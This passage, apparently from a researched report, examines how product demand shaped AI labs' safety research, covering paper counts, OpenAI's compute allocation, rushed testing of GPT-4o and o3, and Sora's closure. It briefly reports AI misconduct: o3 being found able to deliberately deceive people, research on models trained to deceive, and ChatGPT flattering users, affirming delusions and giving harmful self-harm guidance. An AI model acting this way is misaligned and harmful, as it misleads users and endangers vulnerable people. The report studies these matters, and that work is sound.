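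They also judged how strongly reputation, regulation and usefulness to products would encourage a company to do each kind of research. For example, a reputation for safe AI can help a company attract staff and customers, and the company may have to show regulators that its systems meet legal requirements.

The table gives the number of papers in each category and summarises what Delaney and colleagues thought the research would do for a company's products.

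| Approach | Papers | Effect on products |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Large: models respond better to requests |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, but possibly large |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Allows use where failures are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 | May show how to improve models |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Could make models less useful |
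| Honest AI | 3 | Large: fewer false answers |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Little in the near future |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little, beyond allowing wider use |
| Small models trained to misbehave, for study | 1 | Little |
| Safe interaction between AI systems | 0 | Valuable as AI agents spread |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, beyond allowing wider use |

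Human feedback, which includes work on RLHF, accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety tests for 11%. Human feedback's lead fits the usefulness incentive well. Within that category, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that bring benefits quickly, such as having one model grade another's answers, over speculative ones such as debate between AI systems.

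Usefulness explains the rest of the table less well. Honest AI would improve almost any product, yet the labs published only three papers on it. The existing techniques were often very theoretical, and a company might keep a good one to itself. The labs published 19 papers on interpretability, most of them from Anthropic, even though it offered only indirect benefits. Delaney and colleagues thought that Anthropic's values and history might explain this better than commercial incentives. They added that impressive interpretability work helps a company recruit researchers.

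Incentives can also discourage research. A lab that studies deception by training a small model to deceive people risks alarming the public. It also creates evidence that it knew of a danger, which could be used against it in court after an accident. For these reasons, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do little of this work, but they noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered it. They left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis because they could not tell how these would affect the choice of projects, but values seem to have mattered in this case.

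The researchers assessed incentives using their own judgement, not company budgets. The count covers 31 months as a single period, 11 of them before ChatGPT's launch, so it cannot show a trend. Because it excludes work on systems already released, it would not show a fall in research on harm to users. It does show that the labs' published safety research leaned towards methods that also help products, but the labs may have leaned that way before ChatGPT.

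### Companies compared with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, January 2020 to March 2025, and uses a wider definition of safety that includes harm from products in use. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities.

The researchers searched a database for papers with terms such as "language model" and "transformer" in their titles and abstracts, and added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, which gave them 9,439 papers on generative AI. They kept those that contained at least one of 23 safety terms, including "bias", "control" and "testing", which removed about half. They then used a language model to check whether the remaining papers were about safety or reliability, which left 1,178, with 383 from companies and 795 from universities.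 They also used a language model to assign each paper to one of eight categories, again based only on its title and abstract.

Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit among them. If two of a paper's ten authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for 0.2 of the paper and 20% of the paper's citations. By this count, companies had 1,527 papers on generative AI and universities had 3,578. Safety research made up about a sixth of the company total and an eighth of the university total.

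Company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. That change is clearer than any decline in attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues concluded that this attention had waned, leaving most research on ethics and bias to universities. But they also found that companies had given low priority to the study's category for post-deployment risks throughout the period, so ChatGPT's success cannot have started the neglect, which was already there in 2020.

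Google published 969 of the 1,527 company papers, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62, so a trend in the number of company papers is largely a trend at Google. Measuring by citations gives the smaller labs more weight, since OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each and Google's 72. Google DeepMind's total publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Its limits on publication may have contributed, but Microsoft and three of the universities also published noticeably less.

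The dataset is missing some important work. It includes an earlier version of the InstructGPT paper but not the full paper, which has about 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website and left out system cards, and 92 papers in the final dataset had no abstract. The distinction between research before and after release is also not clear-cut. When they looked more closely at the papers on testing, they found that 15% to 35% dealt substantively with deployed systems, with little difference between companies and universities.

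### How much research covers high-risk uses

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of risk: medicine, finance, commercial uses such as advertising and hiring, misinformation, copyright, accuracy, disclosure (including audits and standards), and effects on users' behaviour. They found 67 papers from companies and 217 from universities, and concluded that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed AI.

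The reported percentages are correct, since 67 is about 4% of 1,527 and 217 is about 6% of 3,578. However, both totals include all research on generative AI, most of which is not about safety, so the figures do not mean that only 4% of the companies' safety research concerned high-risk uses.

About one in six safety papers from companies and universities dealt with a high-risk use, according to a rough calculation from the same data. For each area, Strauss and colleagues list the percentage of matching papers that counted as safety research, from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. Applying these percentages gives about 115 safety papers on high-risk uses. Companies and universities together published about 690 safety papers after the adjustment for authorship. The percentages are not broken down by type of institution, so this calculation cannot show whether companies did worse than universities.

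The overall figures of 4% and 6% also combine very different results for individual subjects. For every 1,000 papers on generative AI, companies published about 6 on medicine and 5 on misinformation, while universities published about 15 on each. Universities often have medical schools, which may explain some of the gap in medicine. On accuracy, which includes false statements and coding errors, companies published about 16 per 1,000 and universities about 8. Companies therefore did publish research on problems in their products, and they published most on one that makes customers less willing to pay.

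Companies and universities both published little research on behaviour. Strauss and colleagues' keyword search found six company papers and 16 university papers on subjects such as persuasion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth. None covered addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, but this one did include the term "addictive".

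### Papers on extreme risks since 2023

A newer count covers individual labs from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists technical research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. The list includes interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities and methods for supervising advanced models, but not research on false answers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a project that monitors AI labs, compiled it up to July 2025, and the institute extended it through May 2026.

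| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| All three | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 |

These labs published more papers on extreme risks as their products became more successful. Anthropic's total almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, while it was turning Claude into a large business. Even OpenAI published more of these papers in 2024, the year it dissolved its Superalignment team, than in 2023. Papers usually appear some time after researchers do the work, so some of the 2024 papers may have come from people who had already left or moved to other teams. OpenAI published fewer papers on these risks in 2025.

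Google DeepMind published slightly fewer safety papers each year from 2023 to 2025, although its long-term safety team grew in 2023 and 2024. Its researchers may have spent more time on Gemini, or the company may have blocked the publication of some papers. It published seven in the first five months of 2026, a faster pace than in any of the three previous years.

The numbers are small enough that a different decision about a few papers could change a trend, and minor and major papers count equally. The data also begin after ChatGPT's release, so they can't be used to compare the labs before and after it. But they make it hard to argue that a successful product necessarily drives long-term safety out of a lab's publications. DeepSeek, whose app also became popular very quickly, had no papers on the list in any year, so what a lab's leaders and researchers care about probably matters more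 than whether it has a popular product.

### Conference papers before and after ChatGPT

The best evidence on timing covers the whole field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 34 papers (0.5% of that year's total) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Research on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%.

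The timing of the jump between 2023 and 2024 fits a response to ChatGPT, because conferences accept papers months after researchers begin the work. But the jump could equally be a response to GPT-4, to the public debate about AI risk in 2023, or to powerful models that outside researchers could download and study. Silva's figures do not separate company researchers from academics.

Universities make a poor comparison group for the same reason. They had no chatbot to sell, but ChatGPT gave their researchers something new to study and made the subject fashionable. If companies and universities both published more on alignment after 2022, commercial pressure may not be the cause. Isolating its effect would require a leading lab with similar models, money and staff but no successful product, and none of these counts includes one.

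Silva also found little sign that published safety research moved towards users after ChatGPT. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups in both 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. Only 0.8% of safety papers drew evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of ethics papers. Safety research therefore neglected deployed products well beyond the five companies that Strauss and colleagues studied, and it did so before ChatGPT as well.

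Part of this result follows from Silva's definitions. Silva defined safety narrowly, around highly capable systems and catastrophic risk, and usually put research on social bias under ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also counted some work on robustness and explanation as safety. They found almost equal numbers of purely safety papers (2,874) and purely ethics papers (2,959) from 2020 to 2025, while Silva found nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers over the same period. The two studies also covered somewhat different conferences.

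The language models' classifications add further uncertainty. Silva ran a second model on a sample of the papers, and it agreed with the first in 85% of cases on whether safety or ethics was a main goal. Most of these papers met that criterion, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.46, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much better on whether an abstract mentioned social harm.

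Counts of conference papers also miss much of what the labs publish. Of 2,182 safety papers, Silva counted only 28 on controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous abilities and biological risks. But AI labs often release such work as preprints and blog posts, which Silva did not include. For this reason, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, added preprints from 35 labs and individual researchers to their own collection.

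### Why the papers differ from the staff moves

Some of the contradiction comes from labels. If a chatbot started flattering its users, its developer would probably retrain the model and test the new version before releasing it. Staff could reasonably call this deployment safety because it deals with harm from a product in use, but a paper about the method could count as alignment research before deployment. Strauss and colleagues meant their post-deployment category to include sycophancy, but the language model put several papers on sycophancy and persuasion under alignment or other headings. A paper count would classify much of the work that researchers did on ChatGPT after its launch in the same way.

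Labs also do deployment work that never becomes a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering content, although OpenAI had been building such systems since before ChatGPT. Staff have little reason to write papers when their job is to block fraudulent accounts or to put existing techniques into practice, as Google DeepMind's Gemini Safety team does. Publishing the details of a defence can also help attackers evade it, and a study of harm to users can help someone sue the company.

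Companies do publish some of what they learn, but often in forms that a count of papers would leave out. OpenAI releases regular reports on how it stops malicious use. Anthropic has described people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns. It has also published Clio, a tool for studying conversations without exposing users' private information. According to Strauss and colleagues, Clio covered people using Anthropic's own app but not business customers who reach Claude through the API.

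Internal work must explain part of the gap, since teams of dozens of people were doing it. It is impossible to say how much, because company secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether a large research programme exists. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which repeats the finding of Strauss and colleagues, argues that such research will always struggle inside companies against "more obviously monetizable projects". The argument is least convincing for fraud and false answers, since solving those problems protects revenue. It is more convincing for emotional dependence on a chatbot, where the people most at risk may also be among the product's heaviest users.

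Commercial value also helps explain why alignment research did so well. Research on making better use of human feedback made up 39% of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. The closest equivalents in Silva's conference papers, alignment training and methods for supervising advanced models, made up about 23% of safety research. The categories and years do not match exactly, but companies seem to have favoured the safety research that improves a product fastest. They had discovered its value with InstructGPT, before ChatGPT's success made each improvement worth more.

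Many of the problems alignment researchers study are older than the products, so their work was not necessarily just product improvement. Roytburg and Miller trace the technical field to the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check and how to stop them from exploiting flaws in their goals. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman, who later led work at OpenAI or Anthropic, helped write it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers on safety and ethics and found that safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's abilities, while ethics researchers had long studied injustice and harm that AI was already causing. Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind, but the finding agrees with the other counts.

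Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately, with 83% of collaborations staying within one group. A lab that hired mainly from the safety community would therefore tend to publish on future risks and on models in the laboratory, whatever happened to its products. Strauss and colleagues, who criticize this focus, attribute the companies' choices partly to beliefs about existential risk and partly to commercial incentives.

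Usefulness to products best explains the amount of research on human feedback, while a real interest in long-term risk better explains the interpretability papers and the experiments with deliberately deceptive models. Secrecy and the practical nature of the work best explain why there are few papers on deployed products. ChatGPT's success probably led labs to do more of this unpublished work, because it gave OpenAI millions of users to protect and gave its rivals a reason to release their own chatbots.

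## Product demand takes compute and testing time from research, 2025–2026

Partly because they want more data centres, OpenAI's leaders have spoken fairly openly since 2025 about taking compute from research to serve users. Current and former employees have described research projects that could not get enough compute, a shortage that a list of published papers would not show.

### Who decides which teams get chips

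In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Matthew Berman, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained how the company allocated computing power. Sam Altman and the head of applications, Fidji Simo, set the overall split between research and products. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, divided the research share. A small operations team then moved the chips, often from projects that were winding down to new ones.

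OpenAI researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to a February 2026 Financial Times report that appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Brockman said in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that compute had been scarce for many years and that its allocation caused the company's most intense internal conversations. He said every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get.

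Under this system, safety research can lose compute if Altman and Simo shrink the pool for all research or if the research leaders give safety a smaller share of it. Research and technology executives refused requests from the Superalignment team, which never received the 20% of compute OpenAI had promised. A sudden rush of users shrinks the whole pool, regardless of what the research leaders think of safety.

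### The image generator's launch

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. People used it to redraw photographs in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and ChatGPT gained a million users in under an hour. Altman wrote that the company's graphics processors, the chips that run its models, were "melting". OpenAI delayed the generator's release to free users and temporarily limited how many images people could make.

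In May 2025, Altman said OpenAI had done "a lot of unnatural things" to cope with demand for ChatGPT's image generation, including borrowing compute from research and slowing down some features (Okemwa, 2025, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT's viral Ghibli effect...*). He said that he had never seen a company deal with such an influx and that making an image takes a lot of computing.

Brockman gave the same account at the end of the year, in a video posted by OpenAI. He said the company had made "very painful decisions to take a bunch of compute from research", and that this was "really sacrificing the future for the present". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* treated the video as an excuse for falling behind Google and a justification for data-centre spending that OpenAI's revenue could not cover.

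Both men were asking for more compute, so they had a reason to make the shortage sound severe. But they were also admitting that OpenAI had set back its own research, and Altman said so within two months of the launch. OpenAI moved the compute because more people wanted the product than it had prepared for, as in the first days of ChatGPT, and not because of a rival's release or a safety incident.

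Neither man said how large the transfer was or how long it lasted. They also did not say which research projects lost chips, so there is no direct evidence that safety research did.

### What a surge does to research

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for serving its products. If demand for those products rises by 50%, serving needs 60 units. The lab cannot buy and install more chips within a few days, so research drops from 60 units to 40, losing a third of its compute.

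If safety gets a fixed 10% of the research share, it falls from 6 units to 4, also a third. If the lab kept safety at 6 units, other research would have to fall from 54 units to 34, or by 37%. Even cutting safety completely would free only 6 units, so other research would still fall from 54 units to 40.

The lab can reduce the loss to research by turning some users away. If usage limits hold the increase in serving to 25%, serving takes 50 units and research loses only a sixth of its compute. OpenAI's limits on image generation worked this way.

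If serving demand grows by a fraction *g* and total compute stays the same, research loses a fraction *g* × (serving compute ÷ research compute) of its compute. The loss is larger when serving already uses a large share of the total.

### Estimates of the real split

OpenAI does not publish how it splits its compute spending between research and serving, which means running its models for users. The best estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. It estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, including training, and $1.8 billion on serving. The figures came from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they relied on projections for the last months of the year.

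The $5 billion combines $3 billion for training with $2 billion for research. The documents listed only $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure. R&D took about 74% of the compute spending with this adjustment and 69% without it. A bigger problem is that the figures omit Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, which would raise the share for serving.

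Epoch AI found that only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 R&D spending, some $500 million, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other work. A safety researcher who wants to run a large experiment therefore competes mostly with other experiments, and much less with the final training of the next model.

In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimated from press reports of Anthropic's finances that the company spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving that year, almost exactly the 60–40 split in the example.

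The next table uses the formula and these estimates to show how much research compute each lab would lose if demand for its products rose by 50% and the lab met all of that demand without adding chips.

| Lab and year | R&D share | Serving share | Loss to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 26% | 18% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

By the end of 2025, the same percentage increase in requests would have hurt OpenAI's research nearly three times as badly as in 2024. The company had many more users, so even a modest percentage increase used a lot of chips.

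Over a year or more, a lab can add chips, so research compute can grow even as its share of the total falls. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If 74% of the first figure and half of the second went to R&D, research compute roughly tripled, from about 285,000 chips to 870,000. With the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025, 1.25 million chips, it would still have more than doubled.

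This calculation is rough because it applies full-year shares to December capacity, but the growth is too large for the errors to matter much. OpenAI's products probably paid for some of the growth, through revenue and by attracting investment. The company raised $122 billion in early 2026, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, and much of that will go towards infrastructure.

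Product success thus reduced the compute available to OpenAI's researchers during a launch, but probably increased it over the following year. OpenAI has not disclosed safety researchers' share of the research budget, so it is unclear whether they also got more.

### A week to test GPT-4o

Safety testers also need time with a finished model, and a launch date can limit that time even when chips are plentiful. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework for catastrophic risks, which called for testing whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon.

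The Washington Post reported that the testers compressed the work into a single week to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, defended the results and said that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

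The team also held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time. The team member said the feeling afterwards was "Let's not do it again." OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful and said the company would allow more time in future.

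The fallback plan is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had not decided to ignore a bad result. Many employees had also expected GPT-4o to pass. They complained that OpenAI set the launch date first and then had to fit the tests in before it, which would be much more dangerous with a model that might fail.

### Days to test o3

OpenAI's testers had even less time a year later, according to an April 2025 Financial Times investigation. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) noted that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the tests. OpenAI had allowed up to six months to test GPT-4, but some testers had only days to test o3, a new reasoning model. The interviewees said the tests had become less thorough and testers had fewer resources.

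They were also worried about what OpenAI was testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two of the problems:

- **Fine-tuning.** A tester can give a model extra training on, say, biology, to find out how dangerous it could become in the hands of someone willing to do the same. This takes special data, outside experts and compute. OpenAI had committed itself to such tests but had done them only on older, weaker models.
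- **Checkpoints.** Some tests used a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that OpenAI was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the public would get a different version.

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. It also said that no rule required fine-tuning and that it documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

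Automation plausibly explains some of the change. A test that once took experts weeks may take hours when software asks the questions and grades the answers. But automated testing works best for dangers that testers already know about. One person told the Financial Times that dangerous abilities in GPT-4 were discovered only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A few days of testing would probably not have been enough to find them.

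Evidence from outside testers is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates models for OpenAI, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance. TechCrunch reported these remarks in *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time...*. According to a clarification in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR did not mean to suggest that it had less time than for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. Another outside group, Apollo, found before the release that o3 could deliberately deceive people, and OpenAI published the finding.

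The comparison with GPT-4 also exaggerates the decline somewhat. OpenAI had finished a version of GPT-4 by the summer of 2022, when it had few products to update and no chatbot on the market. By 2025 it was releasing several models a year, each partly based on the last, and could not have spent six months testing each one without changing how the company worked. METR's clarification suggests that much of the decline had already happened by the time of o1.

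People who spoke to the Financial Times gave different main reasons for the hurry. Some pointed to competition from Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. One tester of o3 said that "because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Altman had also promised earlier releases after DeepSeek's success that January.

Demand and competition are hard to separate here. OpenAI could have made its hundreds of millions of users wait if it had no serious rival, and even with rivals it would have lost less by being late if it had few users. The tester saw popularity as a direct cause, but the timing fits competition better, because ChatGPT had been popular for more than two years while several rivals had caught up only recently.

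### The code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 Altman declared a code red in a memo to staff. He wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and called for a "surge" to improve it, according to Fortune (2025) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which did better than OpenAI's models on standard tests.

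OpenAI postponed its plans for advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse (PPC Land, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Altman wanted to delay these projects rather than cancel them. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Wall Street Journal, 2025), Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported that Altman also told the company to pause side projects such as the video generator Sora for eight weeks. They interpreted the order as putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of ambitious projects such as AGI.

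The projects known to be on the list do not quite support that interpretation. Most were new products, and one, advertising, would have brought in money. Altman was mainly moving people from future products to an existing one. None of the reports mentions a safety team or long-term research project that had to stop.

OpenAI's executives described the order as routine. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" and said it was refreshing for a company doing "a bazillion things", Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*. Chen said OpenAI had declared code reds before, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Both executives had reason to sound calm, but if earlier code reds went unnoticed outside the company, this one was probably less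 of a turning point than the headlines suggested.

A rival's success prompted the code red, and OpenAI reacted so strongly because of ChatGPT's own success. About 800 million people were using the chatbot, and investors had valued OpenAI at $500 billion largely because they expected it to make money from those users.

### Researchers outside the main bet

Two months later, ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the large language models behind ChatGPT. Over the previous months, they said, the company had often refused requests for compute from researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little to test their ideas properly. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT. One person said OpenAI had ended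 other projects unrelated to language models over the past year.

A former senior employee said there was some willingness in theory to do other research, but "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets." Another said that labs wanted the best model every quarter, and that such an expensive race pushes a company towards what it already knows how to do.

Jerry Tworek's departure is the best-documented case. Tworek, a vice-president of research, had spent seven years at OpenAI and led its work on reasoning models. He left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was difficult to do there. He hoped to study continuous learning, which would let a model keep learning from new information without losing what it had already learned. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this ended in a stand-off with Pachocki.

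But people familiar with the dispute also gave a scientific reason for it. Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought OpenAI's existing language models were more promising. Making such choices is part of a chief scientist's job, even in a lab with no customers. OpenAI had also backed Tworek's earlier research on reasoning, which became central to its products.

Pachocki's judgement happened to agree with the company's commercial needs. ChatGPT runs on language models, and OpenAI's leaders believe these models are the way to AGI. Brockman said in 2026 that, in his view, the debate about how far text models could go was over: "it is going to go to AGI." Because this belief and the company's business interest both favoured the same research, the refusals alone cannot show which mattered more.

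Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in 2025 and suggested that its economic research was moving away from impartial work and towards promoting the company. Compute had little to do with his departure. Andrea Vallone, who worked on ChatGPT's behaviour towards vulnerable users, also left around this time.

Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the company's advantage no longer depended on having the best model, because hundreds of millions of people were already in the habit of using ChatGPT. If OpenAI's leaders agreed, they would have less reason to take risks in research. Their code red over a better model from Google suggests that they did not fully agree.

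### Does long-term research still get most of the compute?

Chen rejected the employees' account. He said that long-term, foundational research "continues to account for the majority of our compute and investment", with hundreds of projects that researchers started themselves and that looked beyond any single product. He added that using research in real products improved the science by speeding up feedback.

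Chen's claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. If only about half of OpenAI's compute went to R&D of every kind, including training ChatGPT's models, foundational research alone is very unlikely to have received most of the compute. Chen may have meant a majority of the research budget. He may also have counted most work on language models as foundational, since he described the long-term goal as an automated researcher, which OpenAI is building from those models. It is also possible that the split had changed by February 2026.

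If Chen defined the term that broadly, he and the employees could both be right. OpenAI could be spending most of its research compute on experiments with distant goals while giving almost none to researchers with ideas outside language models. This would favour safety projects that study current language models over theoretical work or work on other kinds of system.

A later figure from OpenAI also makes it harder to argue that products had left research in general short of resources. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher in mid-August 2026 was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. AI agents now do much of the troubleshooting that once slowed researchers down. However, the figure is an average and doesn't show how large the experiments were or who ran them. A team could run many small experiments because it could not get enough chips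 for a large one.

### The end of Sora

OpenAI released the Sora app in September 2025. People could put themselves into short AI-generated videos and share them, and OpenAI hoped the app would grow into a social network. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. But downloads had fallen by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the app.

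In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI states that it ended the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the end date for developers' access. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* instead presents Sora as having lost compute without being shut down. The confusion probably arose because OpenAI kept the research team. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026) that the team would continue to work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics.

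The decision seems to have been sudden. Seven weeks before the announcement, Simo had praised Sora on a podcast and hinted that it would come to ChatGPT, and OpenAI had updated the app's content policies only the day before. The closure also ended a planned partnership in which Disney would have invested $1 billion in OpenAI and licensed more than 200 characters to it.

Heath (2026) attributes Sora's closure to competing demand for chips in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*. Generating video takes a lot of computing, and OpenAI wanted the chips for its business products and for Codex, its coding tool (not the older model of the same name). Difficulty agreeing content deals also contributed.

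Brockman gave a more technical reason in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He said Sora's models are "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models, and that OpenAI did not have the resources to develop both for products. OpenAI was still investing in ChatGPT's image generator, he said, because unlike Sora it uses the same underlying technology as GPT.

The image generator and Sora were both sudden hits that used a lot of compute, but the image generator also kept its audience and could benefit from improvements to OpenAI's main models. OpenAI closed Sora, despite its early popularity, once it had neither advantage. The closure returned a team of researchers from a consumer app to longer-term work, whereas ChatGPT had drawn many of their colleagues away from such work.

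### Coding and business customers

OpenAI was closing Sora partly to catch up with Anthropic, whose Claude Code had become popular with software engineers. Lightcap had admitted in December 2025 that OpenAI lacked some business products of this kind, such as assistants that work through a company's own code under employees' direction. Early in 2026 Simo told staff that OpenAI was looking for areas to give less priority. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, in remarks Futurism quoted from The Wall Street Journal. Calcalist's *Code red* also described the change as a response to Anthropic's success with business customers.

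Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had fallen behind because its models, which had always done very well in programming competitions, had not learned to work with real companies' messy code. Around mid-2025, OpenAI formed a team to find the gaps and build training exercises that resembled everyday software engineering, including interruptions. By the time of the interview, Brockman thought OpenAI had caught up.

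This changed the research itself as well as how much compute it received. Brockman said OpenAI had begun to treat the model and the product as one project, so that while developing a model, researchers thought about how people would use it. Researchers working on ChatGPT in 2023 had done something similar in response to their own users' complaints, but this time much of the pressure came from a rival's users.

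Brockman denied that OpenAI was simply abandoning consumers for businesses. Its two highest priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that could solve hard problems, and it did not have enough compute even for those. By June 2026, businesses and consumers each brought in roughly half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief.

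Coding agents could take much more compute from research than the image generator did. An agent may work for hours on one request, while a chatbot usually answers within seconds or minutes. Brockman said in June 2026 that perhaps 10 million to 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. He also said there would not be enough compute in the world to meet demand. If he is right, OpenAI could use almost any number of chips to serve paying customers, and the compute left for research would depend on how much its leaders chose to reserve.

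On the day OpenAI announced Sora's closure, Altman handed responsibility for safety to Chen and for security to Brockman so that he could concentrate on raising money and building data centres. This put safety under one of the executives who divide the research compute. Chen could use that position to protect the safety teams' share of chips when product demand surges, but he would have to take those chips from other researchers who also report to him.

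## Harm to ChatGPT users becomes a safety priority, 2025–2026

Until 2025, OpenAI's safety staff worked mostly on the dangers of people deliberately misusing AI models and of future models too capable for humans to supervise. ChatGPT's huge audience created a different problem. Some users with no bad intentions came to harm after the chatbot flattered them, agreed with their delusions or gave them dangerous answers during a crisis.

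OpenAI's investigations team searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. One of the first signs of a problem came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it.

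### Warnings from 2020 to 2024

OpenAI had already seen this problem on a smaller scale. In 2020 Replika, an app that offers chatbot friends, was using OpenAI's language model. Many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, some users wrote on forums that they needed the chatbots to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance.

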